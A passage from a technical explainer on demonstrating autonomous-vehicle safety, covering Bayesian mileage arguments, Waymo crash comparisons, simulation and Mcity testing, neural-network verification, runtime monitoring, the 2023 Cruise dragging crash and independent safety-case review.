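The calculation above leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it drives its first mile. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible crash rate, and updates it as the car accumulates miles. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate.

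*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed largely at City St George's. The analyst states only a partial belief, which many different priors would satisfy, and the method uses whichever of those priors gives the most pessimistic answer.

Suppose the engineers are willing to state a probability θ that the fatal crash rate is no higher than some low value ε, and want confidence c that it is no higher than r. If the fleet has had no fatal crash, the most pessimistic prior puts the whole probability θ at ε, because among the good rates this one makes a clean record least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above r, where the rate is unacceptable but a clean record does least to rule it out. Bayes' rule then gives:

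c = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−rn)]

Solving for the mileage:

n = [ln(c / (1 − c)) − ln(θ / (1 − θ))] / (r − ε)

The table applies this to the American death rate, with ε set at a tenth of that rate and c at 95%.

| Belief, before driving, that the car is at least ten times safer than the human rate | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
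| 95% | None |

An engineer who starts out 90% sure that the fleet is good needs little more than a quarter of the 275 million miles. One who starts out 50% sure needs slightly more than 275 million, because "95%" means different things in the two calculations. In the first it describes how rarely a bad fleet would produce such a good record, and in the Bayesian one it is how strongly the engineer should believe that the fleet is good.

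The danger, shown in the last row, is that somebody can claim to be 95% sure at the start, which assumes the conclusion and removes any need for test driving. The method makes pessimistic assumptions about everything the engineers leave unstated, but it includes no check on their value for θ. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, therefore recommend it where the car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing. For the campus shuttle, such reasons might include a simple, separately built device that limits its speed. An assessor would need to examine those reasons at least as closely as the mileage.

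Early versions of the method were for equipment such as nuclear protection systems, where engineers expect no failures during testing. Road vehicles do crash, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends the mathematics to records that contain failures, which change the result drastically. If engineers say only that the failure rate is probably below ε, the most pessimistic prior can put all of that probability at a rate of zero. One death would then disprove the favourable belief, and no later mileage could restore it.

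The engineers can prevent this by also stating a floor for the crash rate, since no car's rate is exactly zero. With θ at 90% and a floor of one-thousandth of the human rate, one death raises the required mileage from 76 million to about 700 million. This large increase depends heavily on the floor, which few people could estimate with any precision.

### What a software update does to the record

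All these formulas assume that r stays the same throughout the n miles, but developers change their software often. Strictly, each version has its own crash rate, which can be measured directly only from the miles that version has driven.

Even Waymo could not meet a rule this strict. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. Comparison with the June total, allowing for a difference in the cities included, implies that the fleet drove 90 to 100 million miles in six months. At that pace, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for about a year and a half to collect 275 million miles on one version.

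Most updates leave most of a car's behaviour unchanged, so miles driven before an update are still good evidence. But counting them in full assumes that the update did no harm, which is what the developer is supposed to show. To learn from the trend across versions, Zhao and colleagues applied software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's road tests. These models describe how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults. The researchers measured failures by disengagements, when a human test driver took over. Such a model can predict the next version's performance only if the next update resembles the earlier ones. Disengagements are also a rough measure of danger, since a cautious test driver takes over more often.

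Another approach combines the old driving record with prior confidence that the software has no faults. The old miles support that confidence, but the engineers still need a reason to believe the change introduced no new fault. Lorenzo Strigini of City has worked on this approach, in research cited by *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

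Waymo pools the miles from all versions of its driving system. It argues that the pooled record measures the overall effect of its cars on road safety, and that it uses a separate process to decide whether each new version is ready. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the overall effect. A consistently low crash rate over a long series of updates is also some evidence that the release process works, but it is less reassuring about an update that replaces the main perception model or a sensor.

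### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same mileage can provide more evidence about them. Waymo's researchers have published several comparisons of its vehicles with human drivers. One covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the work to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which the British government has cited. They divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

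Waymo now applies the same methods to its 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes confidence intervals in charts and data files. The approximate counts and intervals below are calculated from its published rates and reductions, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
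|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of street Waymo uses, excluding motorways. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. The human and Waymo figures both include all crashes, regardless of fault.

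Many human drivers do not report crashes to the police, but Waymo must report even minor contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The researchers therefore raise the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. That estimate is national and may be wrong for these cities, but without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

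The San Francisco benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, deserves more scrutiny. San Francisco accounts for less than a third of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected at the human rate, so an error in its benchmark would noticeably change the overall result. Such an error could hardly reverse the result, because Waymo also reports reductions of 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles.

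The 95% figure for serious injuries is less certain than it looks. It is based on three crashes, and Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report. Crashes without a report stay "unknown", so the true number of serious crashes may be higher. The intervals in the table account for chance but not for missing reports or errors in the benchmark.

The comparison between Waymo vehicles and human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, even if it may have contributed, because police data leave out such crashes for human drivers too. That makes the comparison fairer but could hide crashes that a Waymo vehicle causes by stopping abruptly. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and there is no crash-rate comparison with sober, attentive ones because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The researchers also cannot adjust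 for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

Waymo's cars have improved most on types of crash that a careful driver can avoid. Injury crashes at junctions are down 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down only 48% and make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The published figures do not separate rear-end crashes in which Waymo's car hit the vehicle in front from those in which another driver hit Waymo's car.

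#### Who wrote the studies and who held the data

Waymo studied its own cars. *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the main papers after peer review, but Waymo's later website updates do not go through a new review each time. The crash reports are public through NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat its calculations, so an outside researcher can check the arithmetic and try a different benchmark. However, Waymo alone supplies its cars' mileage, and an error in that figure would affect every rate.

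Insurance claims provide a partial check. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent vehicles with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage. Using a source other than police reports for the data on human drivers strengthens the case, but the study is not fully independent. An earlier paper in the same line of work, covering 3.8 million miles, shares three of its six authors with Waymo's own crash studies.

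*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. It uses data from 2021 to 2024 for every driverless operator that reports to NHTSA. If junction crashes fall more than crashes overall, they should make up a smaller share of the total, and the paper reports results consistent with Waymo's on this point. This corroborates the pattern, but a dangerous fleet and a safe one could have the same mix of crash types.

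Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have caused or been involved in far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the same city streets. The findings do not apply to other companies' cars, and they would only partly support a safety case in Britain, where traffic, road layouts and human crash rates are different.

### Simulation and its credibility

Waymo's driving record is too short for studying deaths, so the company has used simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The result is encouraging, but the reconstructions cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they leave out any that only software would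 cause.

Developers therefore also generate scenarios that have never happened. They might take an ordinary event, such as another car cutting in, and vary the gap, the speeds and the weather. Most random combinations are uneventful, so researchers at the University of Michigan developed "accelerated evaluation", which concentrates on the dangerous ones and then corrects the results for that bias. They reported that it could reduce the testing needed by a factor of 300 to 100,000.

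Suppose one lane change in 10,000 leaves a gap of less than 5 metres, and engineers simulate 10,000 lane changes but give half of them a gap that short. The car crashes in 50 of these 5,000 runs and in none of the others. It therefore crashes in 1% of short-gap lane changes, and since these happen once in 10,000 lane changes, the estimated risk is one crash per million. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million simulated lane changes to produce 50 crashes. In general, engineers draw each scenario x from a distribution q(x) in which dangerous scenarios are more common than on real roads. They correct for this by weighting each result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often the scenario occurs on real roads.

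The risk estimate is only as accurate as p(x). If short gaps occur once in 2,000 lane changes, the true risk is five times the estimate. The simulated drivers must also react as real ones do. If the engineers feed the true positions of objects directly to the car's decision software, they leave out perception and the failures that machine learning makes most likely.

United Nations guidance on automated driving advises assessors to consider a simulator's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Accuracy is the easiest of these to test, because engineers can run the same scenario in the simulator and on a track. Suppose the campus shuttle stops 2.1 metres from a dummy pedestrian in simulation but only 1.2 metres away on the track. The simulator might still help engineers choose which scenarios to run on the track, but it could not support a claim that depends on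 a half-metre margin. Engineers should compare the two on scenarios they did not use to adjust the simulator. Good agreement on dry tarmac is also little evidence that the simulator is accurate on ice.

A high pass rate can be meaningless if the test scenarios are not linked to real traffic. A car that passes 99% of 10,000 scenarios could be excellent if the scenarios are almost impossible, or dreadful if they are routine. Strigini and others argued in a 2025 conference paper that scenario-based testing needs a statistical foundation. One way to provide it is to weight scenarios by how often they occur, but nobody has good frequencies for very rare events.

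### Mcity's own test

The University of Michigan has turned some of these ideas into a test for complete vehicles. Mcity, its purpose-built test site, opened in July 2015. The university built it with the state transport department and companies, according to Liu's *Safety Assessment for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2023). Mcity (2024) describes the Mcity Safety Assessment Program as a method for demonstrating that a vehicle is safe before it uses public roads. The program combines the Mcity ABC Test with the SAFE TEST, which comes from a related transport research centre with the same director.

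ABC stands for accelerated evaluation, behaviour competence and corner cases. Accelerated evaluation concentrates on risky encounters, as in the lane-change example. Behaviour competence requires the vehicle to show ordinary driving skills. Corner cases are rare, difficult situations that a vehicle with those skills might still fail to handle.

Peng (2020), then Mcity's director, set out how to run and score the behaviour competence part of the test. Peng related the work to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an automated Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Federal accident investigators then called for a tighter safety process. Mcity staff first demonstrated the test in 2021, and the University of Michigan's *First demonstration of Mcity’s test concept for highly automated vehicles* (2021) presents it as an independent, standardised method that carmakers and regulators could use.

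A track test of this kind is good at finding unsafe vehicles but is much weaker as proof that a vehicle is safe because, like a short driving record, it covers too little driving. If a car completes 60 randomly chosen runs without a failure, the Poisson formula gives 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than one run in twenty, and passengers would not accept a failure rate close to that limit. Mcity would need thousands of runs to demonstrate acceptably low failure rates, so it needs accelerated evaluation as well as a track.

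Developers could also tune a car to pass if they knew the scenarios in advance. Testers can prevent this by varying the speeds and timings without announcing them. Mcity's industry partners could also create a conflict of interest, depending on whose vehicle was on the track. A $5.1 million award from the US National Science Foundation pays for equipment that lets people use the site remotely, which may help by making it easier for other researchers to repeat a test.

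### Proofs about neural networks

Sampling always leaves some cases untested. Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every case in a model. For a neural network f that sorts inputs into classes, the usual property is local robustness. The network is robust at an input x if no small change alters its answer:

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

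Here ε is the largest input change allowed, not the crash rate from the earlier section. One way to prove robustness is to calculate a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes. If the gap between the highest class score and the others is large enough, no input change smaller than ε can give another class the highest score.

Like the fog proofs for the stop-sign detector, such a proof covers only the inputs examined. A network can also be provably robust and still give the wrong answer. If it classifies a crouching child as a litter bin, the proof may show only that it would do the same for every nearly identical picture. The small changes must also be defined mathematically, which is easy for a slight change to each pixel but hard for a child turning to face the other way.

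Large networks are also harder to verify because, in the worst case, the work needed for an exact proof grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Approximate methods scale better but may fail to prove a property that is true. Engineers can verify some limited properties of large image networks, but they cannot prove that a detector will find every pedestrian, since nobody can state that claim mathematically.

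### DeepDECS and the proof of a controller

York's DeepDECS method addresses whether a whole machine is safe when its network sometimes makes mistakes. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) measure how often the network errs, then construct decision software that provably meets its requirements despite those errors. They do not try to prove the network itself correct. York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme funded part of the work.

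The main example is a robot carrying goods between waypoints while another moving object may cross its path. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait or go. The probability of avoiding a collision must be at least 0.9. Within that limit, the designers want the best trade-off between safety and journey time. The network has five inputs, such as the other object's speed and angle, and layers of 40, 19 and 2 nodes. It has about 1,000 learned numbers, compared with millions in a camera-based detector.

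The first of the method's three stages measures the network's errors on test data. Calinescu and colleagues sort the results by whether the network passes certain checks, because it may be more reliable when it does. One is the robustness proof described above. Another simply asks whether the network is at least 80% confident in its answer, after an adjustment that makes its confidence more realistic. On 49,000 test cases, the confidence check separated good predictions from poor ones:

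| True situation | Network correct when it passes the check | Network correct when it fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 93% of 2,482 cases | 89% of 3,139 cases |
| Not on a collision course | 95% of 26,361 cases | 50% of 17,018 cases |

When the network fails the check and the path is clear, its prediction is no better than chance. The controller can use this information because the same check runs while the robot is working.

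In the second stage, a program adds these error rates to a Markov chain, a model made of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Each state includes, for example, whether another object is present and whether the robot is waiting. In this model, an object is nearby 80% of the time and on a collision course in a quarter of those cases, so a robot that never waited would collide 20% of the time.

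The third stage searches for a good controller. With one check, the designers must set four probabilities of waiting, one for each combination of the two predictions and the check passing or failing. Trying each probability in steps of 0.1 gives 14,641 controllers. A program called PRISM calculates the collision probability and journey time of each, and the designers discard any that fall short of 0.9. In the experiments, controllers that used both checks came closest to what a robot with perfect perception could achieve. Calinescu and colleagues also applied the method to a system that keeps the driver of a partly automated car attentive, using data from human volunteers.

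### From the model to the world

Calinescu and colleagues describe the resulting controllers as "guaranteed" to meet their requirements. The guarantee applies to the Markov chain. It holds for a real robot only if the test data represent the conditions the robot will meet, which the paper states as an assumption, and the other probabilities in the chain are correct.

An assessor would also question how the model treats repeated mistakes. Each time the robot waits and looks again, the chain draws a new prediction with the same error rates, regardless of any earlier mistake. But low sun can cause the same mistake at every look, which would make the calculated risk of collision far too low.

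The proved property covers only one leg of a journey, between two waypoints. If each leg only just met the 0.9 limit, and the risks were independent, a robot would complete ten legs without a collision about 35% of the time. Calinescu and colleagues assume that collisions damage the robot but are not catastrophic. The same limit would be unacceptable for a shuttle among hospital patients. Calinescu and colleagues also tested the robot only in simulation, using a simulator that had also supplied the network's training data.

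Other recent methods have a similar gap between the model and the real world. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the sensor and perception network with a table of probabilities for each set of environmental conditions, estimated from recorded data. This allows analysis of systems whose networks are too large to examine directly, and is more realistic than using one error rate for both sunshine and fog, but the proof covers the tables rather than the real sensor and network. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to build new controllers while the robot is running, using fresh error estimates when conditions change. The robot can adapt to conditions its designers did not measure, but it may use a controller that no assessor has seen.

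Proof is still valuable for the decision software because it can rule out whole classes of design mistakes that testers might miss, such as a rule that sends the robot forward after an unreliable prediction. But the probabilities used in the proof come from testing, and rare events require many test examples. To justify using a missed-pedestrian rate of one in a million, testers would need about 3 million independent examples without a miss, by the same formula that gives 275 million miles for deaths.

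## Keeping the safety case valid after deployment

Tests and proofs describe one version of a system in the conditions its engineers expected. A safety case that an assessor accepted before the campus shuttle began carrying passengers may be false a year later because the shuttle or its operating conditions have changed.

The setting may have changed. If scaffolding blocks a pavement, people who used to walk beside the road now walk in it. The company may also have changed the shuttle by retraining the detector or fitting a new camera. People also adapt. Once staff learn that the shuttle always stops for them, some will step out without looking, and the company's data on pedestrian behaviour will be out of date. Finally, an assumption may have been wrong from the start but only come to light after a year of driving.

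Software can detect some of these changes by comparing new pictures with the training data. If the shuttle starts running at night, for example, its pictures look different. But sometimes the correct answer changes while the pictures stay the same, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift (p(y|x) changes while p(x) does not). If the hospital decided that the shuttle must treat mobility scooters as pedestrians, the detector would still label them as vehicles, and no analysis of the pictures alone would reveal the problem.

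### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Hodge and colleagues review many ways to calculate the score. The simplest uses the confidence of the network being monitored. A network that sorts pictures into classes gives each class k a raw score z_k, then converts the scores into numbers that resemble probabilities:

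p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

If even the highest p_k is low, the picture may be unfamiliar. Checking this takes almost no extra computing, but networks can be highly confident about pictures unlike anything in their training data.

Distance methods take the network's internal description of a new picture, which is a long list of numbers, and measure how far it lies from those of the training pictures. Density methods estimate how common pictures like the new one were in training. Reconstruction methods work like SMIRK's anomaly detector. Other methods check for disagreement among several networks, but Hodge and colleagues consider the usual versions inadequate for most safety-critical systems in operation.

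Some newer methods use foundation models, which are trained on huge, general datasets. In one study, such a model detected unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones with over 90% accuracy, given only the names of the unfamiliar classes. This approach is less useful when a detector is most needed, because engineers may not be able to name every unfamiliar class in advance. The model's training data may also have included similar images.

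To set the threshold, engineers run the detector on familiar pictures kept out of training. If they choose the score that only 1% of these pictures exceed, the false-alarm rate is 1%. They then run the detector on unfamiliar pictures to count how many it misses. This measurement is less reliable because the engineers must choose the unfamiliar pictures, and a detector that recognises snow as unfamiliar may not react to a person in a carnival costume.

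When an alarm goes off, the shuttle might slow down, stop or signal a remote operator for help. It should also save the picture so engineers can investigate it and perhaps add similar pictures to the training data.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the shuttle takes ten pictures a second and one in 1,000 is unfamiliar enough to matter. In 100,000 pictures, or nearly three hours of driving, 100 are unfamiliar. The table shows three possible thresholds, with invented error rates.

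| Threshold | Missed-detection rate | False-alarm rate | Unfamiliar pictures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 5% | 5 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Medium | 15% | 1% | 15 | 999 | 8% |
| High | 40% | 0.1% | 40 | 100 | 38% |

If b is the base rate (the share of pictures that are unfamiliar), m the missed-detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the last column is:

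(1 − m)b / [(1 − m)b + f(1 − b)]

At the medium threshold, the shuttle's detector raises a false alarm every ten seconds, even though it is wrong about only 1% of familiar pictures. There are so many familiar pictures that 1% of them far outnumber the unfamiliar ones. If snow makes a fifth of all pictures unfamiliar and the error rates stay the same, more than 95% of alarms will be correct. A burst of alarms is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than a single alarm.

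The best threshold depends on how the shuttle responds to an alarm. Braking hard every ten seconds would make it unusable and could injure passengers, whereas slowing slightly might be tolerable. The shuttle could wait for five alarms in a row before responding, but it would travel nearly 3 metres while waiting, and successive pictures tend to share the same mistake.

An unfamiliar input can be harmless. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, whose software may become uncertain under a black ceiling that has no effect on its task. A network can also make a dangerous mistake about a familiar image without triggering an alarm. The system's response to an alarm can also cause harm. SMIRK did not brake for pedestrians whom its anomaly detector rejected as unfamiliar, although an unfamiliar object in the road is usually a good reason to slow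 down.

Few of the papers in the review report how long their methods take to run, and even fewer report the worst-case time. Without it, an assessor can't tell whether a method is fast enough for a shuttle that must react within a second.

### Safety performance indicators

Unfamiliar pictures are only one sign that a safety case may be failing. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to use safety performance indicators. Each indicator links a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false when the threshold has not been crossed.

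Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators are meant to warn of harm in advance, for example by counting unexpected activations of a backup system. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive the measurements from the safety case itself. They go through the argument and ask what could happen in use to defeat each part of it. Their example is a self-driving car's object detector:

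| What the operator monitors | Trigger | Claim in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians across the fleet | More than 10% above the test rate, per 1,000 miles | The detector meets its safety requirement |
| Camera pictures | Pictures fall outside the range used in testing | The tests cover the operating conditions |
| Vehicle hardware | Somebody modifies the vehicle | The test vehicle represents the real one |
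| Software version | The car runs an unapproved version | Engineers developed the detector properly |

This method is better than monitoring whatever data the car happens to collect, because it gives each measurement a purpose. The first trigger is hard to use because a detector that misses a pedestrian leaves no record of the miss. The operator therefore needs another way to find misses, such as a second sensor or people who check samples of the recordings.

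Chance alone can also set off the trigger. If the test rate was five misses per 1,000 miles, six misses in 1,000 miles would be enough. By the Poisson formula, an unchanged detector would produce six or more about 38% of the time. Over 100,000 miles, with 500 misses expected, the probability of a false trigger falls to about 1%. A hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover that distance in ten days, but a single campus shuttle would take years.

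Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set the 10% margin so that the detector would still meet its safety requirement when the trigger went off. Breaching the margin would therefore show that the detector was performing worse than in testing, but not that it had become unsafe. This departs from the strict definition in UL 4600 but gives engineers time to act.

Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom work for Volkswagen companies, list ways a set of indicators can fail. It may not cover enough of the safety case, or its warnings may come too late to prevent an accident. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves, for instance by recording every accident that no lower-level indicator predicted. Such records would reveal gaps, but only after an accident.

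### Assurance cases that change with the system

Somebody still has to revise the safety case after a breach. A dynamic assurance case uses software to help keep the argument and evidence up to date as the system and its surroundings change. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) says that practical applications remain scarce.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) automate part of the work of keeping the safety case valid for a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. If radiation passes a first limit, the robot slows down. Above a second limit, it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it.

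The team built two mathematical models of the robot. They used the first, written in a language called RoboChart, to check properties such as whether every radiation reading leads to the correct speed. They analysed the second with PRISM, the program used in DeepDECS, to calculate probabilities such as the chance of entering a forbidden zone. When an engineer saves a change to the list of properties PRISM checks, new software reruns the analysis and produces an updated argument in goal structuring notation.

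Engineers manually link the RoboChart results to the argument and label the claims that need monitoring. The paper describes monitors that would reopen a claim if confidence in it fell below, say, 95%, but leaves building them to future work. The study used models of the robot and no operating data.

Automatic updating prevents copying errors and outdated results, but people still have to judge what the results mean. Several of the PRISM properties compute a probability but do not specify an acceptable value. The paper's models make the robot stop where it is in an emergency, whereas its discussion of regulation describes an "immediate withdrawal". Rerunning the proofs would not reveal this contradiction, which matters because somebody may have to enter a highly radioactive area to fetch a stationary robot.

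### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped on top of her and then dragged her along the road. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the crash from investigations that Cruise had commissioned.

The pedestrian was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the taxi's. A human driver hit her at 21.7 mph, threw her into the taxi's path and fled. About two seconds before the impact, the taxi's software had predicted paths for the driver's car and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. Braking immediately would have prevented the taxi from hitting her, but it hit her at 18.6 mph.

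The taxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second before moving again. According to Cruise, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and so tried to pull over. A map error contributed, because the software did not register that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres), although her lower legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout. It stopped because it detected a slipping wheel, and it never identified that a person was underneath.

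Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was harm without a malfunction, which ISO 21448 covers. Pulling over was meant to reduce risk, but it was safe only if the software had confirmed that nobody was under the car. Koopman recommends that a vehicle wait for a remote assistant before moving after a collision. A useful leading indicator would have been the number of times a taxi moved off after hitting something it had not identified. Even harmless cases would have cast doubt on the claim that pulling over was safe.

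Cruise also reacted slowly to what its remote assistants could see. These contractors had live video and sound within five seconds, while the taxi was still moving. Yet Cruise first classified the crash as minor, and its crisis team did not confirm the dragging until 3:45 the next morning. Cruise kept the rest of its fleet on the road, and its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event". Rarity was a poor reason to continue, because other cars with the same software probably shared the weakness that the crash had exposed.

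#### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise did not mention the dragging when it described the crash to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, and technical problems prevented that part of the video from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but left the dragging out of its written report and another report on 11 October. NHTSA's *Consent Order* says that Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, a day later than the date Koopman gives.

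California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. But San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials had seen the whole video on 3 October and discussed the dragging with Cruise. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators. It based its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents, but interviewed no regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, and concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead. Quinn was working for both Cruise and GM, and Bryant Walker Smith (2024) observed in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's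 report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge that went further than Quinn's conclusion. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the charge as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors could revive the case if the company broke the terms. In September, it had already agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. The chief executive had resigned, and Cruise had cut 24% of its workforce.

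NHTSA also required Cruise to report every 90 days on software updates, traffic violations and the measurements it used to judge safety. The reports had to include the thresholds for those measurements and any benchmarks that would require Cruise to reduce operations. They gave NHTSA regular access to safety performance indicators, but only for one company and only after a serious crash.

Quinn and Exponent were not asked to assess Cruise's safety engineering practices, and neither did. Their reports therefore do not show whether Cruise had ever properly justified having its vehicles pull over after a collision.

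### Who should re-examine the case after an update

A correction can create a new hazard. If Cruise's cars stayed still after every minor bump, they might block an ambulance. The company that makes a change should therefore first work out which claims the change affects, which Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call an impact assessment. If the company finds a problem, it must either show why the claim still holds or reduce the risk, perhaps by lowering the vehicle's speed or grounding the fleet. It should also revise the safety case to include any temporary limits.

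Someone must be responsible for combining the information. For self-driving cars, the manufacturer, the fleet owner and independent garages may each hold part of it. UL 4600 also requires companies to record which software version produced each set of indicator data and to consider whether an update needs new indicators. Otherwise, good results from an old version could hide a problem in the new one.

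The amount of code that changes is a poor guide to how much checking an update needs. It is better to ask which evidence the update makes unreliable. For the campus shuttle, a sensible division might be:

| Change | Evidence in doubt | Who should re-examine it |
|---|---|---|
| New wording on the passenger screen | Usually none, unless it gives safety instructions | The company's safety team |
| A different camera | Tests that used the old camera | The safety team, with an independent assessor checking the new tests |
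| A retrained pedestrian detector | All test results for the detector | An independent assessor |
| Driving at night | Most of the evidence on perception and pedestrian behaviour | An independent assessor, and the regulator if its permission covers only daylight |

A full review of every update would be expensive and could delay safety fixes. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research showing that current impact assessments are largely manual and tend to overestimate how much of a safety case a change affects. They propose sorting claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after each update. Software could then repeat proofs that need little computation, while people reviewed the claims with the most serious consequences.

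Small updates can also add up to a detector that no outsider has examined, even if each one passes the company's own review. The company should therefore compare each new version with both the version it replaces and the last one that an independent assessor examined. Because the company saves time and money by classifying an update as minor, the assessor should also check a sample of those decisions.

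## How an independent reviewer examines a safety case

Assessors cannot repeat all the work behind a safety case, so they have to choose which parts to read closely, which tests to repeat and when to stop. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an air traffic control system whose safety case may run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents.

### Scope and access

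Suppose the shuttle company hires an independent assessor before it carries its first passengers. They must agree on which software version, route and claims the assessor will examine, and who will receive the findings. The assessor also needs the hazard list, the test images, the development log and permission to talk to the people who run and maintain the shuttle. An assessor who sees only the finished argument can check its logic but not whether the evidence is true.

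One British government contract, published on the official notice site Contracts Finder, requires the independent safety auditor to check that the safety targets are justified, assess whether the evidence is fit for purpose and suggest improvements. The auditor must also write a plan within four weeks of winning the contract, and the customer's safety manager has to accept it. This gives the customer some control over where the auditor looks, so the shuttle's assessor should insist on the right to follow a problem outside the agreed plan.

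The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, which maintains the standard for goal structuring notation, recommends several reviews during a project. An assessor who sees the argument early, before most of the evidence exists, cannot approve it but can say whether the argument so far has a serious flaw. To stay independent of the design, the assessor should leave any corrections to the company.

### Checking the argument and the evidence

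The working group sets out the review as a series of steps, each harder than the last. An assessor who cannot complete a step should usually stop and send the case back.

The assessor begins by identifying the claims, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them. In a badly written case, this can take so long that the group calls it "industrial archaeology". The assessor then looks for structural faults, such as circular arguments or unsupported claims, some of which software can find. Finally, the assessor checks whether the author has explained enough. For example, a claim that the shuttle keeps to an "appropriate" speed means nothing until the author defines "appropriate".

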